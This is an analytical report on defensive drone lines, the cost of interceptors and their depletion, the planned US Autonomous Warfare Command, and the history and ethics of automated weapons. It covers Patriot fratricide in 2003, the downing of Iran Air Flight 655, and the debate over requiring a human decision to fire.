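| Patriot, two shots | $4 million | 2 | $8 million | 229 to 1 |
| Interceptor drone, claimed success rate | $4,000 | 1.7 | $6,700 | 0.19 to 1 |
| Interceptor drone, sorties flown | $4,000 | 4.2 | $16,800 | 0.48 to 1 |

The two rows for interceptor drones use different Ukrainian statements. President Zelensky claimed an average success rate above 60 per cent, which means at most 1.7 attempts per kill. But Ukraine's commander-in-chief said the 6,300 sorties in February produced just over 1,500 kills, or about 4.2 sorties per kill. The higher figure probably includes flights that found no target and drones that returned, so it overstates how many drones Ukraine used up. Even at 4.2 drones per kill, the defender spends about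 half as much as the attacker.

The best evidence on how many Patriots it takes to destroy a target comes from ballistic missiles, which are much harder targets than Shaheds. Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology* counts 30 Patriots fired at 13 Iranian missiles at al-Udeid air base in Qatar, or 2.3 per missile, but only 1.1 interceptors per missile over the whole June 2025 war.

The ratios depend on the prices used. Siegel gives about $80,000 for the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed, which would lower the ratio for a single Patriot to 50 to 1 and make the interceptor drones compare even better. Siegel also quotes the counter-drone executive George Howell, who says that a Patriot chasing a $30,000 drone "is not really how the engagement is being fought". If he is right, the top rows of the table describe a mistake that commanders mostly avoid, though they can avoid it only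 while they have something cheaper to fire.

An interceptor's price also excludes the cost of the crew and radar. *Дешевый дрон не означает дешевое сбитие* ("A cheap drone doesn't mean a cheap kill"), from the Ukrainian outlet Delo.ua, gives a hypothetical example in which a unit fires 200 interceptors at $10,000 each to destroy 100 jet drones and spends another $400,000 on detection, staffing and maintenance, so each kill costs $24,000. The article adds that a more expensive missile can be better value if it hits the first time and the cheap interceptors need three attempts. A charity that buys drones for Ukraine's army estimates that stopping one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*.

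Firing an interceptor that costs more than the weapon it stops can still make sense if the target it protects is worth more than the interceptor. Iran destroyed a radar belonging to a THAAD missile-defence battery, and CBS News' *Iran War could cost $2 billion per month, Congressional Budget Office estimates* gives the price of such a radar as roughly $500 million. Firing a hundred Patriots to save it would have cost less. The ratio of interceptor cost to weapon cost is a guide to which side will run short first. At $35,000 each, the 942 drones that Russia launched in a day would have cost about $33 million, the price of eight Patriots.

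### How quickly the interceptors ran down

The CBO estimated in September 2026 that the United States had used between half and two-thirds of its combined stock of Patriot, THAAD, and Navy SM-3 and SM-6 missile interceptors since June 2025. The Military Times headline, *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026), gives only the upper figure. Replacing the interceptors fired in the Iran war up to 1 August would cost $13.1 billion, and rebuilding the stocks would take at least five years even if factories speed up.

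The Pentagon doesn't publish its stocks and didn't answer CBO's questions, so CBO compared reported firings with the number of missiles the Pentagon had ever bought, and warned of considerable uncertainty. CSIS reached similar figures for the Patriot from budget documents. It estimated that stocks fell from 2,330 missiles before the war to 1,030 at the April ceasefire, according to AP's *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles* (2026), and to fewer than 1,000 after the fighting in July. THAAD stocks were down about 38 per cent, according to Military Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026).

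Replacing used missiles takes years. The United States received 172 Patriot missiles in fiscal 2026 and used more than 1,000 in the Iran war, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). At that pace, replacing a thousand would take nearly six years. CSIS expects production to rise, and its *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that replacement will take three years or more for Patriot and THAAD missiles and about two for the naval missiles. The Pentagon's spokesman said the military had everything it needed.

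Crews with fewer interceptors may fire fewer at each incoming missile. Mark Cancian of CSIS told AP that this would raise the share of missiles getting through only "a little". The size of the increase depends on how often each interceptor hits. If each hits 90% of the time and misses are independent, firing one instead of two raises the share getting through from 1% to 10%.

Interceptor drones can save Patriot missiles by shooting down Shahed drones, but they can't stop ballistic missiles. Cancian and his co-author see "no good alternatives to Patriot and THAAD" for that job. An attacker facing a good drone line can still fire ballistic missiles over it.

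### Four lines compared

| Line | What it has to cover | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's front | Roughly 1,000 km of active fighting | In daily use |
| NATO's and the EU's eastern flank | More than 3,000 km of land border with Russia and Belarus | Partly built, with much still planned |
| Korean Demilitarized Zone | A strip about 250 km long and 4 km wide | Soldiers, mines and artillery hold it, with sensors and drones in support |
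| Taiwan Strait | Water about 130 km wide at its narrowest | Mostly plans and early purchases |

Only Ukraine's line has faced a sustained attack. It has inflicted such heavy losses on large armoured assaults that during 2025 Russia increasingly sent infantry forward in twos and threes, on foot or on motorcycles, often in fog that hid them from drones. They took ground, but slowly and with very heavy casualties. Russia also plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and similar weapons, according to captured documents that Zelensky described in a speech reported by Zoria.

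A defensive line is in some ways harder to run for the countries on NATO's eastern flank because they are at peace, and their armies can't mine the main road to the border or jam a region's airwaves every night. About twenty Russian drones flew into Poland in September 2025, and allied fighter jets shot down a few of them with missiles that cost many times more than the drones. The European Commission then proposed a shared drone defence that would begin working by the end of 2026 and be complete a year later. Military Times reported that the effort had run into political and technical hurdles by March 2026. Poland and the Baltic states are also building their own ditches and bunkers.

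Korea has the shortest land line and the most soldiers per kilometre. South Korea tried out sentry guns there more than a decade ago. In December 2022 five small North Korean drones crossed the border, and South Korea failed to shoot down any of them. One reached the edge of the no-fly zone around the president's office in Seoul. South Korea's defences failed to detect and hit a handful of drones, so the North did not need to saturate them. North Korean artillery can also hit Seoul without any soldiers crossing the demilitarised zone, and a drone line would not prevent that.

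In the Taiwan Strait, drones would attack an invasion fleet. Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of US forces in the region, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" and make the invaders miserable for a month while other forces arrived. Taiwan has planned to buy about 50,000 drones by 2027. Most of the small drones used to hold Ukraine's front couldn't cross the strait, and ships at sea can't be resupplied with new models every few weeks.

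The salvo equation applies here with the roles reversed. Suppose an invasion fleet has 100 landing ships, each of which takes four hits to sink, and its guns can stop 600 drones. An attack by 800 drones would sink 50 ships, but 600 would sink none. On this crude model, a half-finished drone force might be useless, so it matters how many drones the Pentagon has managed to buy.

### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

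The Pentagon launched its Replicator program in August 2023, with China in mind, and promised thousands of autonomous systems for air, land and sea by August 2025. Press accounts at the deadline reported hundreds. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, says that some drones were unfinished or still concepts when officials selected them. The program's GARC boats were poorly suited to long missions. The Switchblade 600, a flying munition that the Pentagon bought widely, cost about $100,000 and performed poorly against jamming. In exercises, software often failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of machines.

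Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which sells such drones, called Replicator's results not "that bad". The program did get money to new suppliers. But a drone that fails under jamming doesn't reach its target, so even the number delivered overstates what the program achieved.

The Pentagon gave the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2025, then put that group under an office for unmanned systems in mid-2026. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the work would move again, to an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the command would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army or Navy. According to Ryan, in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, it would have its own staff, budget,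 purchasing powers and career paths. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service would also set up a matching command.

A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial capability. The command's approved mission is to lead the Pentagon in autonomous warfare and "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", while "winning the cost exchange". The team must discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. Creating such a combatant command requires legislation, but according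 to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

The new command would support the regional commands, including the one responsible for Taiwan, so it would mainly supply and prepare forces for others to use. Its hardest job may be deciding when to buy. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, complained in September, in remarks Ryan quotes, that a new generation of drones can appear before the army has finished buying the last one. Ukraine uses up its drones quickly, so it can keep switching to newer ones, but a country that stores drones as a deterrent has to throw old ones away. Hegseth seems to accept this. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes him as saying the lesson from Ukraine is that the ability to adapt matters more than any one type of drone.

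### Whether a line deters or only delays

Ukraine's front is weak evidence about deterrence, because Russia invaded before Ukraine built its drone line. Persuading a government to stop a war it has started is usually harder than persuading it not to start one. Still, Russia's plan to spend $12 billion suggests that an attacker may respond to a better defence by buying more drones.

A defensive line that only slows an attack can still deter an attacker who needs to win quickly. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) that governments attack when they expect a quick, easy victory and tend to hold back when they expect a long war of attrition. His argument fits Taiwan well, since China would want troops ashore before American forces could gather. It also fits the Baltic states, which are so small that an invader might hope to overrun them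 in days. But delay only helps if reinforcements arrive, and the shortage of interceptors makes that less certain. CBO warned that the shortfall would be especially serious in a war over Taiwan, because China has so many ballistic and cruise missiles.

An attacker who saves up enough drones and sends them to one place can saturate any of the four lines. The defender can respond with mobile reserves, spare radars, and cheap weapons to fire when the first layer runs out. These measures don't guarantee that the line will hold, but they raise the number of drones the attacker has to gather first, which takes time and may reveal the plan.

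### Soldiers behind the drones

Drone lines reduce the number of people who must sit in a trench, but they create many other jobs. Lazar's Group alone has 1,700 people flying and building drones. At February's rate of 4.2 sorties per kill, stopping all 942 drones of that day in March with interceptors would have taken nearly 4,000 flights. If one crew can manage eight flights in a shift (an assumption, and perhaps a generous one), that would have required almost 500 crews on duty, all in the right places. Supplying the interceptors would have been easier, since nearly 4,000 of them is less than three days' deliveries.

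Automation could cut this number a lot if it let one pilot supervise ten interceptors. Until automation works reliably, a line under heavy attack needs more trained people than a quiet one, and overnight shifts wear them out. The line also needs infantry to hold ground in fog and to deal with the few attackers who get through.

South Korea has the strongest reason to hope that drones will reduce the number of soldiers it needs. Its low birth rate helped shrink its armed forces by about a fifth in six years, to some 450,000 by 2025. Yet its defence ministry responded to the spread of drones by announcing that it would train half a million "drone warriors", more people than it had in uniform. This need for people can help a small country with a powerful ally. The ally can provide some of the radar and drone crews near the border, and those crews also serve as a tripwire, because an attack that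 killed them could draw the ally into the war.

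## Why defenders let weapons fire on their own, and what has gone wrong

Militaries began letting ships and air-defence batteries fire on their own because crews had too little time to react or faced too many missiles at once. Drone makers also automate firing because jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone.

### The seconds a crew has

A missile that skims the waves spends most of its flight hidden behind the curve of the Earth. A radar 15 metres above the sea can't detect one flying at 5 metres until it is about 25 kilometres away. The missile then reaches the ship in 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, or 28 seconds if it flies at 900, which is more than twice the speed of sound.

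The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 4 kilometres out, its interceptors average 1,000 metres a second, and the radar and crew need ten seconds to identify the target. (These three figures are only illustrative.)

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 83 s | 28 s |
| From detection until it is 4 km away | 70 s | 23 s |
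| Subtract identification | 10 s | 10 s |
| Subtract the interceptor's flight | 4 s | 4 s |
| Left for a decision | 56 s | 9 s |

A trained operator can accept what the screen shows in nine seconds but probably needs longer to question it, while fifty-six seconds is enough time to ask a superior.

The crew may also want time to check whether the first interceptor missed and, if so, fire a second. If that check takes five seconds, the time for the first decision falls to 44 seconds against the slower missile. Against the faster one, the crew would have to fire the first interceptor about two seconds after detection, before anyone had identified the target. Raising the radar to 30 metres would extend its view to about 32 kilometres but add only seven seconds against the faster missile.

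Defenders let weapons fire on their own because machines can react quickly enough to an attack. Rapier, a British air-defence missile, launched six seconds after detecting a target, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

In a mass attack, defenders must divide these seconds among many targets. The US Navy built its Aegis combat system for this problem after live-fire failures in the 1960s. CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a discussion of Aegis with Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, describes the threat as a large number of anti-ship missiles attacking a group of ships at almost the same time.

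Even a leading critic of automated air defence accepts this argument. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that a mass ballistic missile attack could overwhelm operators who tried to control each shot, and that a high level of automation is clearly necessary there. He objects to using the same settings when most aircraft in the sky are friendly.

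### How Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot divide the work

SIPRI counted at least 89 countries that had automatic air defences by 2017. Crews can generally run these systems either with a human in the loop, who must approve each attack, or with a human on the loop, who supervises the system and can stop it from firing.

| System | What the crew sets beforehand | What the machine then decides | How a person stops it |
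|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Automatic or manual mode; limits on target speed | Which object is a threat, when to fire and whether it has destroyed the target | Override the gun or switch it to manual |
| Aegis | Conditions for automatic action | Which objects meet the conditions | Abort the attack or take back control |
| Patriot | Automatic or semi-automatic mode; launchers on standby or ready | What kind of object it has detected and, in automatic mode, whether to fire | Halt the attack, or abort the missile in flight |

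The Phalanx gun fires at whatever gets past a ship's missiles. Its computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path would hit the ship, and whether its speed is within the set limits. In manual mode the gun recommends firing and a sailor pulls the trigger.

None of these tests shows whose aircraft it is, and SIPRI notes that such short-range guns rarely carry equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. The guns can also fire at a decoy as if it were a missile. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

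Aegis links a ship's radar and computers to its longer-range missiles. Operators control it through "doctrine statements". *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text, describes these as settings that define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions. The Navy doesn't publish its real settings, but in an invented example, a captain might tell the system to fire at any unidentified object flying towards the ship below 50 metres and at more than 250 metres a second. The captain has then approved an attack on a class of objects, perhaps hours before one appears.

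Navies reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, according to SIPRI. FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, a set of naval training notes, describes another safeguard, a state of readiness in which sailors must take further steps before any weapon can fire, even if the fire-control system is already set to engage automatically.

Patriot is a land-based system that shoots at both aircraft and ballistic missiles. MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot's computers classify each object and show the result to the crew as an icon on a screen. The system also sends a coded radio query, called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), that friendly aircraft should answer. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

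Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers the mode reasonable for that job, since friendly aircraft don't fly that high and mistakes matter less in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft do fly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on it.

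### Two guns on land

Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the Demilitarized Zone, with prototypes in 2006. It has heat-sensing cameras, a laser rangefinder and a machine gun or grenade launcher, and it treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy. It asks the person for a password. If the person gives a wrong answer or none, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its gun.

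Accounts differ on who decides to shoot. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University found that the robot could fire in a "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode" or leave the decision to a soldier. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman said the robots "cannot automatically fire" at what they detect. The study may have described a capability that the army never switched on, but the spokesman denied that the robots had it. South Korea keeps the programme secret, including the number of guns deployed, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

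The US Marine Corps' new counter-drone gun raises a similar question. In July 2026 the Corps chose Bullfrog, a 300-pound robotic mount that aims an ordinary machine gun. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reports that Marines will add it to L-MADIS, a drone defence on two light vehicles that has so far relied heavily on jamming. The prototype contract is worth $6.2 million.

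Bullfrog finds, tracks and aims at a target, but an operator must approve the shot. Its range is 800 metres. A Shahed-type drone flying at 50 metres a second crosses that distance in 16 seconds, so a person has time to approve. A jet drone at 650 km/h crosses it in less than four and a half seconds. If several jet drones come at once, the Marines will be tempted to remove the approval step.

TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* cites company footage of the Bullfrog gun switching from aerial objects to ground targets. The maker, Allen Control Systems, replied that the gun can identify people but that "robust software protections" prevent it from attacking them without human oversight. Software protections are weaker than physical limits because someone can change them without altering the gun's hardware.

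Allen Control Systems calls Bullfrog an "autonomous weapon system" in a press release, but it would be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition if an operator approves every target. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes a complaint that arms companies emphasise autonomy in their marketing and play it down when bodies such as the United Nations scrutinise them. The company's two descriptions of Bullfrog fit this complaint fairly well.

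### Finishing an attack without the link

An enemy can't easily jam the cable between a ship's gun and its crew a few metres away. A drone pilot in Ukraine may be ten kilometres from the drone, and the signal often fades in the last seconds of an attack even without jamming.

The software that lets a drone finish its attack after losing its link to the pilot is often called terminal guidance. The pilot flies towards a vehicle by video and marks it on the screen. The software stores the pattern of pixels inside the mark, finds it again in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. If the link then fails, the drone continues its attack. If a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its link 300 metres from the target, nobody can control it for the last 12 seconds.

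In this case a human has still chosen the target. The main risks are that the situation changes in those 12 seconds or that the software switches to a similar-looking object, such as the next truck in a column. If the pilot loses the link before marking a target, the drone can complete the mission only if its software searches the area, recognises a type of target such as a tank, and picks one. The same camera and processor can often be used both to track a chosen target and to find one, so only the software has to change.

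In 2026 it was still unclear how often drones in Ukraine also chose the target. The best-known drone that may do so is Russia's V2U. Ukrainian military intelligence has published a list of its components, including an American-designed AI processor. The list shows what the drone's computer could run, but not whether a person marked the target in a particular attack. Ukraine also has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as dangerous and lawless. The V2U may still choose its own targets, and if jamming keeps getting worse, both armies will want drones that can.

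### Interceptors in orbit

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to include interceptors in orbit. They would hit a long-range missile while its engines were still burning, before it could release its warheads and decoys. The engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, with solid-fuelled missiles at the shorter end.

If a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect the launch and work out a rough course, and the interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach the missile, then 15 seconds remain for a decision. That is barely enough time to get a president on the phone.

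The designers could allow more time for a decision by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer. On a simple model, the area that an interceptor can cover grows with the square of its flight time. Cutting the flight from 120 seconds to 90 would give the decision-maker another 30 seconds, but the system would need almost 1.8 times as many interceptors. Allowing more time for a human decision therefore makes the system more expensive, and it is cheapest when a person has authorised the shot in advance.

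In its first minute of flight, a rocket carrying a satellite looks much like a missile, and sensors may not yet be able to tell where a real missile is heading. Shooting down a Russian or Chinese rocket on a peaceful flight could start the kind of crisis the shield was built for. Operators could reduce this risk by telling the system about announced launches and limiting it to certain areas, but an unannounced test would still look like an attack.

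### Two aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended and almost certainly stopped them all.

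The first aircraft was a British Tornado. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed a battery to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and the crew accepted the classification and fired. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have prevented this, but the Defense Science Board found that IFF performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. Batteries also had weak links to other radars, so crews had little chance to check what they saw on their screens against other radar data.

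Commanders then tried to give themselves a second look. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, which meant that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This arrangement led to the second shooting:

1. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire.
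3. The batteries below him were still in automatic mode. He either didn't know this or forgot it.
4. The first launcher to become ready fired at once.
5. The interceptor reached the area and switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile there, but there was a US Navy F-18.

Because of the safeguard, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubts the crew that fired knew it was shooting at an aircraft.

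In each case the operators trusted the software, as the Army had taught them to. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software", as they might need to during a heavy missile attack. But Patriot engaged only nine missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Suppose a computer identified every missile correctly and misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. It would still raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. Patriot did better than that, but two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, and those two killed three people.

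The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement. Hawley agrees that crews should question the system, but he doubts that people can supervise it reliably. A general summed up the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He had warned the Army about these problems in a paper in 1992, and later tests still produced similar errors. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules require. (Experiments on automation bias support his worry.)

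After the second shooting, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. Getting that approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew, not the system, decided to fire, and the system had better information than they did.

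The Vincennes and another warship were near the Strait of Hormuz that morning when Iranian gunboats headed for a Pakistani merchant ship, according to the Pentagon's account in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The Vincennes sent a helicopter to look, and opened fire when the Iranians turned their guns on the helicopter. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an American archive of diplomatic history, adds that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters while chasing the boats.

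Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai minutes later, at 9:47 by the ship's clock and 10:17 in Iran. The airport also served Iranian military aircraft. Sailors in the cruiser's command centre began reporting a radio code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the ship's data tapes recorded only the airliner's civilian code. The cruiser's crew radioed the aircraft several times and got no answer.

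Some officers on the Vincennes believed the aircraft was descending to attack. The Aegis system had correctly shown that it was climbing, SIPRI reports, but the officers were under stress and already expected a fighter. The crew of another warship, the USS Sides, looked at the same aircraft and decided it wasn't hostile. Seconds later the Vincennes fired two missiles.

The first official account repeated the crew's error. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, initially said that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the usual air corridor. The Navy's investigation found that it was climbing, at a lower speed and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigation faulted one officer for passing information to the captain without checking it properly. The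 Pentagon withdrew an administrative censure when it approved the findings, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

Crowe defended Captain Will Rogers by saying he "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft was harmless, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. But this defence treats an aircraft as a threat until it is shown to be harmless. The incident also shows how little extra time can help. The crew had nearly four minutes, about four times what the table above allows against a 300-metre-a-second missile, and used them to collect reports that reinforced its fears.

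An automatic rule limited to low, fast missiles would probably have spared Flight 655, which was at about 10,000 feet and climbing. This supports narrow automation, but it hardly supports letting a machine fire at anything it classifies as a fighter, which is much closer to what went wrong with Patriot.

### Why a missile is an easier target than a person

The case for autonomous weapons is strongest when a ship is under missile attack. The missile has no one on board, and very few harmless things fly low over the sea towards a warship at 300 metres a second. The crew knows where the gun is, can warn other ships and aircraft to stay away, and can switch it off. If the gun does not fire, sailors may die within a minute. For these reasons, American policy exempts some defensive systems from its extra reviews.

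A weapon's surroundings matter as much as its purpose. Apart from landmines, designers first automated targeting mostly at sea and in the air. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), published by Stop Killer Robots, calls these settings generally less complex than land. The organisation campaigns against autonomous weapons, but the history supports this view. SIPRI notes that the ship-based Phalanx can fire at boats, while its land version fires only at incoming projectiles, apparently because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is greater on land.

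A weapon that roams in search of people loses most of these advantages. It can't tell a soldier from a farmer by speed and direction. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, but the sign of this may be a gesture that a camera misses. The longer the weapon searches, the less its commander knows about who is nearby, and once jamming cuts its communications link, nobody can correct it.

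A weapon that stays in one place can still be unsafe. The Patriots that hit the Tornado and the F-18 were defensive batteries on the ground, and the F-18 was shot down because of a false missile detection. The SGR-A1 is also stationary, and few civilians enter the Demilitarized Zone. But North Korean soldiers occasionally cross it to defect, and they are unlikely to know the password.

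## Arguments for and against requiring a human decision to fire

A person watching the screen might spare a North Korean defector who reaches a sentry gun without the password. Campaigners want the law to guarantee that someone is watching. In a joint statement before treaty talks in November 2026, Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) warned of unlawful killings, algorithmic bias, weaker accountability and harm to human dignity. Philosophers and lawyers developed most of these arguments more than a decade ago.

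### Dignity

Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to hand the decision to kill to a machine. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, made a similar case to the Human Rights Council in 2013. Put simply, the argument runs:

1. Killing someone is legitimate only if a person has weighed the reasons for it and could have decided not to.
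2. A machine that matches sensor readings to a target profile doesn't weigh reasons. It treats the victim as an object that fits a pattern.
3. Killing by such a machine therefore wrongs the victim, even if the victim is a lawful target whom a soldier would also have shot.

The best reply is that war has rarely met the first condition. An artillery crew shelling a wood doesn't know who is in it, and a bomber crew seldom knows more. Asaro's side can answer that the artillery officer at least chose that wood at that moment. But a commander who sends a drone to search the same wood for the next ten minutes has made almost as specific a choice. If machines killed fewer people by mistake, requiring a human decision would also mean accepting more civilian deaths to ensure that people were killed only by human decision.

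The dignity argument applies only to killing people. Nobody's dignity suffers when a gun shoots down a missile.

### Responsibility

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. His premise was that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for deaths like these, and he found no one who could be. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose badly. The commander sent it out but didn't choose this target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them fully but aren't responsible enough to take the blame.

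His critics reply that the commander took the risk. An officer who releases a weapon he can't predict is reckless, like someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground, and he is to blame for the deaths. If the weapon passed thorough tests and fails once in ten thousand uses, the deaths are an accident, like those from a shell that falls short. A human decision doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for a mistake either, as the Vincennes case showed.

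Sparrow's argument is strongest in cases between recklessness and accident, where officers knew of a risk and reasonably accepted it, and the weapon then did something that would have been a crime if a soldier had done it. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states pay for such harm whether or not anyone was at fault. That would compensate victims' families but still leave them without a person to blame.

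### Judgments the law requires

The laws of war require *distinction*, which means directing attacks only at combatants and military objects. They also require *proportionality*, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Attackers must also take *precautions*, such as checking the target and calling off the attack if the facts change.

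Critics of autonomous weapons say that machines can't make these judgments. Telling a soldier from a farmer on camera is hard, and judging proportionality is harder. Suppose a drone finds a rocket launcher next to a farmhouse with two people inside. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, an attack may be lawful, but if its crew abandoned it last week, the same attack probably isn't. The drone's camera would show the same scene in both cases, because the difference lies in what is happening elsewhere in the war.

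Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that the law binds people, who can make these judgments before launch. A commander can pick an area without civilians and a type of target that is always military, such as a tank, so that the machine only has to recognise that type. This works for a half-hour search of empty desert, but less well for a long search among villages.

### Prediction

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the Geneva Conventions, asked states in 2021 to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants a ban on those that target people, and limits on where, for how long and against what the rest may operate. It argues that a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't apply the legal tests.

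Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argued in 2026 that machine learning has made this problem worse. Aegis and Patriot follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace after an accident, whereas newer software learns its rules from examples and may fail without warning on anything unfamiliar. The group cites Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in images, whose image recognition was trained on pictures from the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until its makers added pictures of Ukraine. Enemies can also cause such failures on purpose. Researchers have made software read a stop sign as a speed limit by putting pieces of tape on it.

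One reply is that commanders can't fully predict an infantry platoon either, and that testing and narrow tasks make a machine predictable enough. Human approval also wouldn't catch every error. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that if an enemy has corrupted a system's training data, the operator can't detect it at the time. An operator can catch a mistake that is visible on video, such as a school bus selected as a target, but has no way to check the machine's judgment if the screen shows only an icon labelled "launcher".

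### The case against the requirement

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks machines could behave better than soldiers. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) he argued that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, none of which a robot feels. A robot can also hold its fire until someone shoots at it, since only hardware is at risk. He cited a US Army survey from Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that they should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that would violate them.

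Nobody has shown that such a governor works in a real battle, and Arkin himself has supported a moratorium until machines can meet the legal standard. Robots also lack the feelings that make some soldiers refuse an order to massacre people. A software fault affects every copy of the software, not just one checkpoint as a fault in one soldier's judgment would.

Even if Arkin is right, his argument doesn't require removing the human decision to fire. A governor that can only block fire would work just as well on a weapon that also needs human approval. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes similar Australian research from 2018 on weapons that would recognise and avoid attacking protected objects and people showing signs of surrender.

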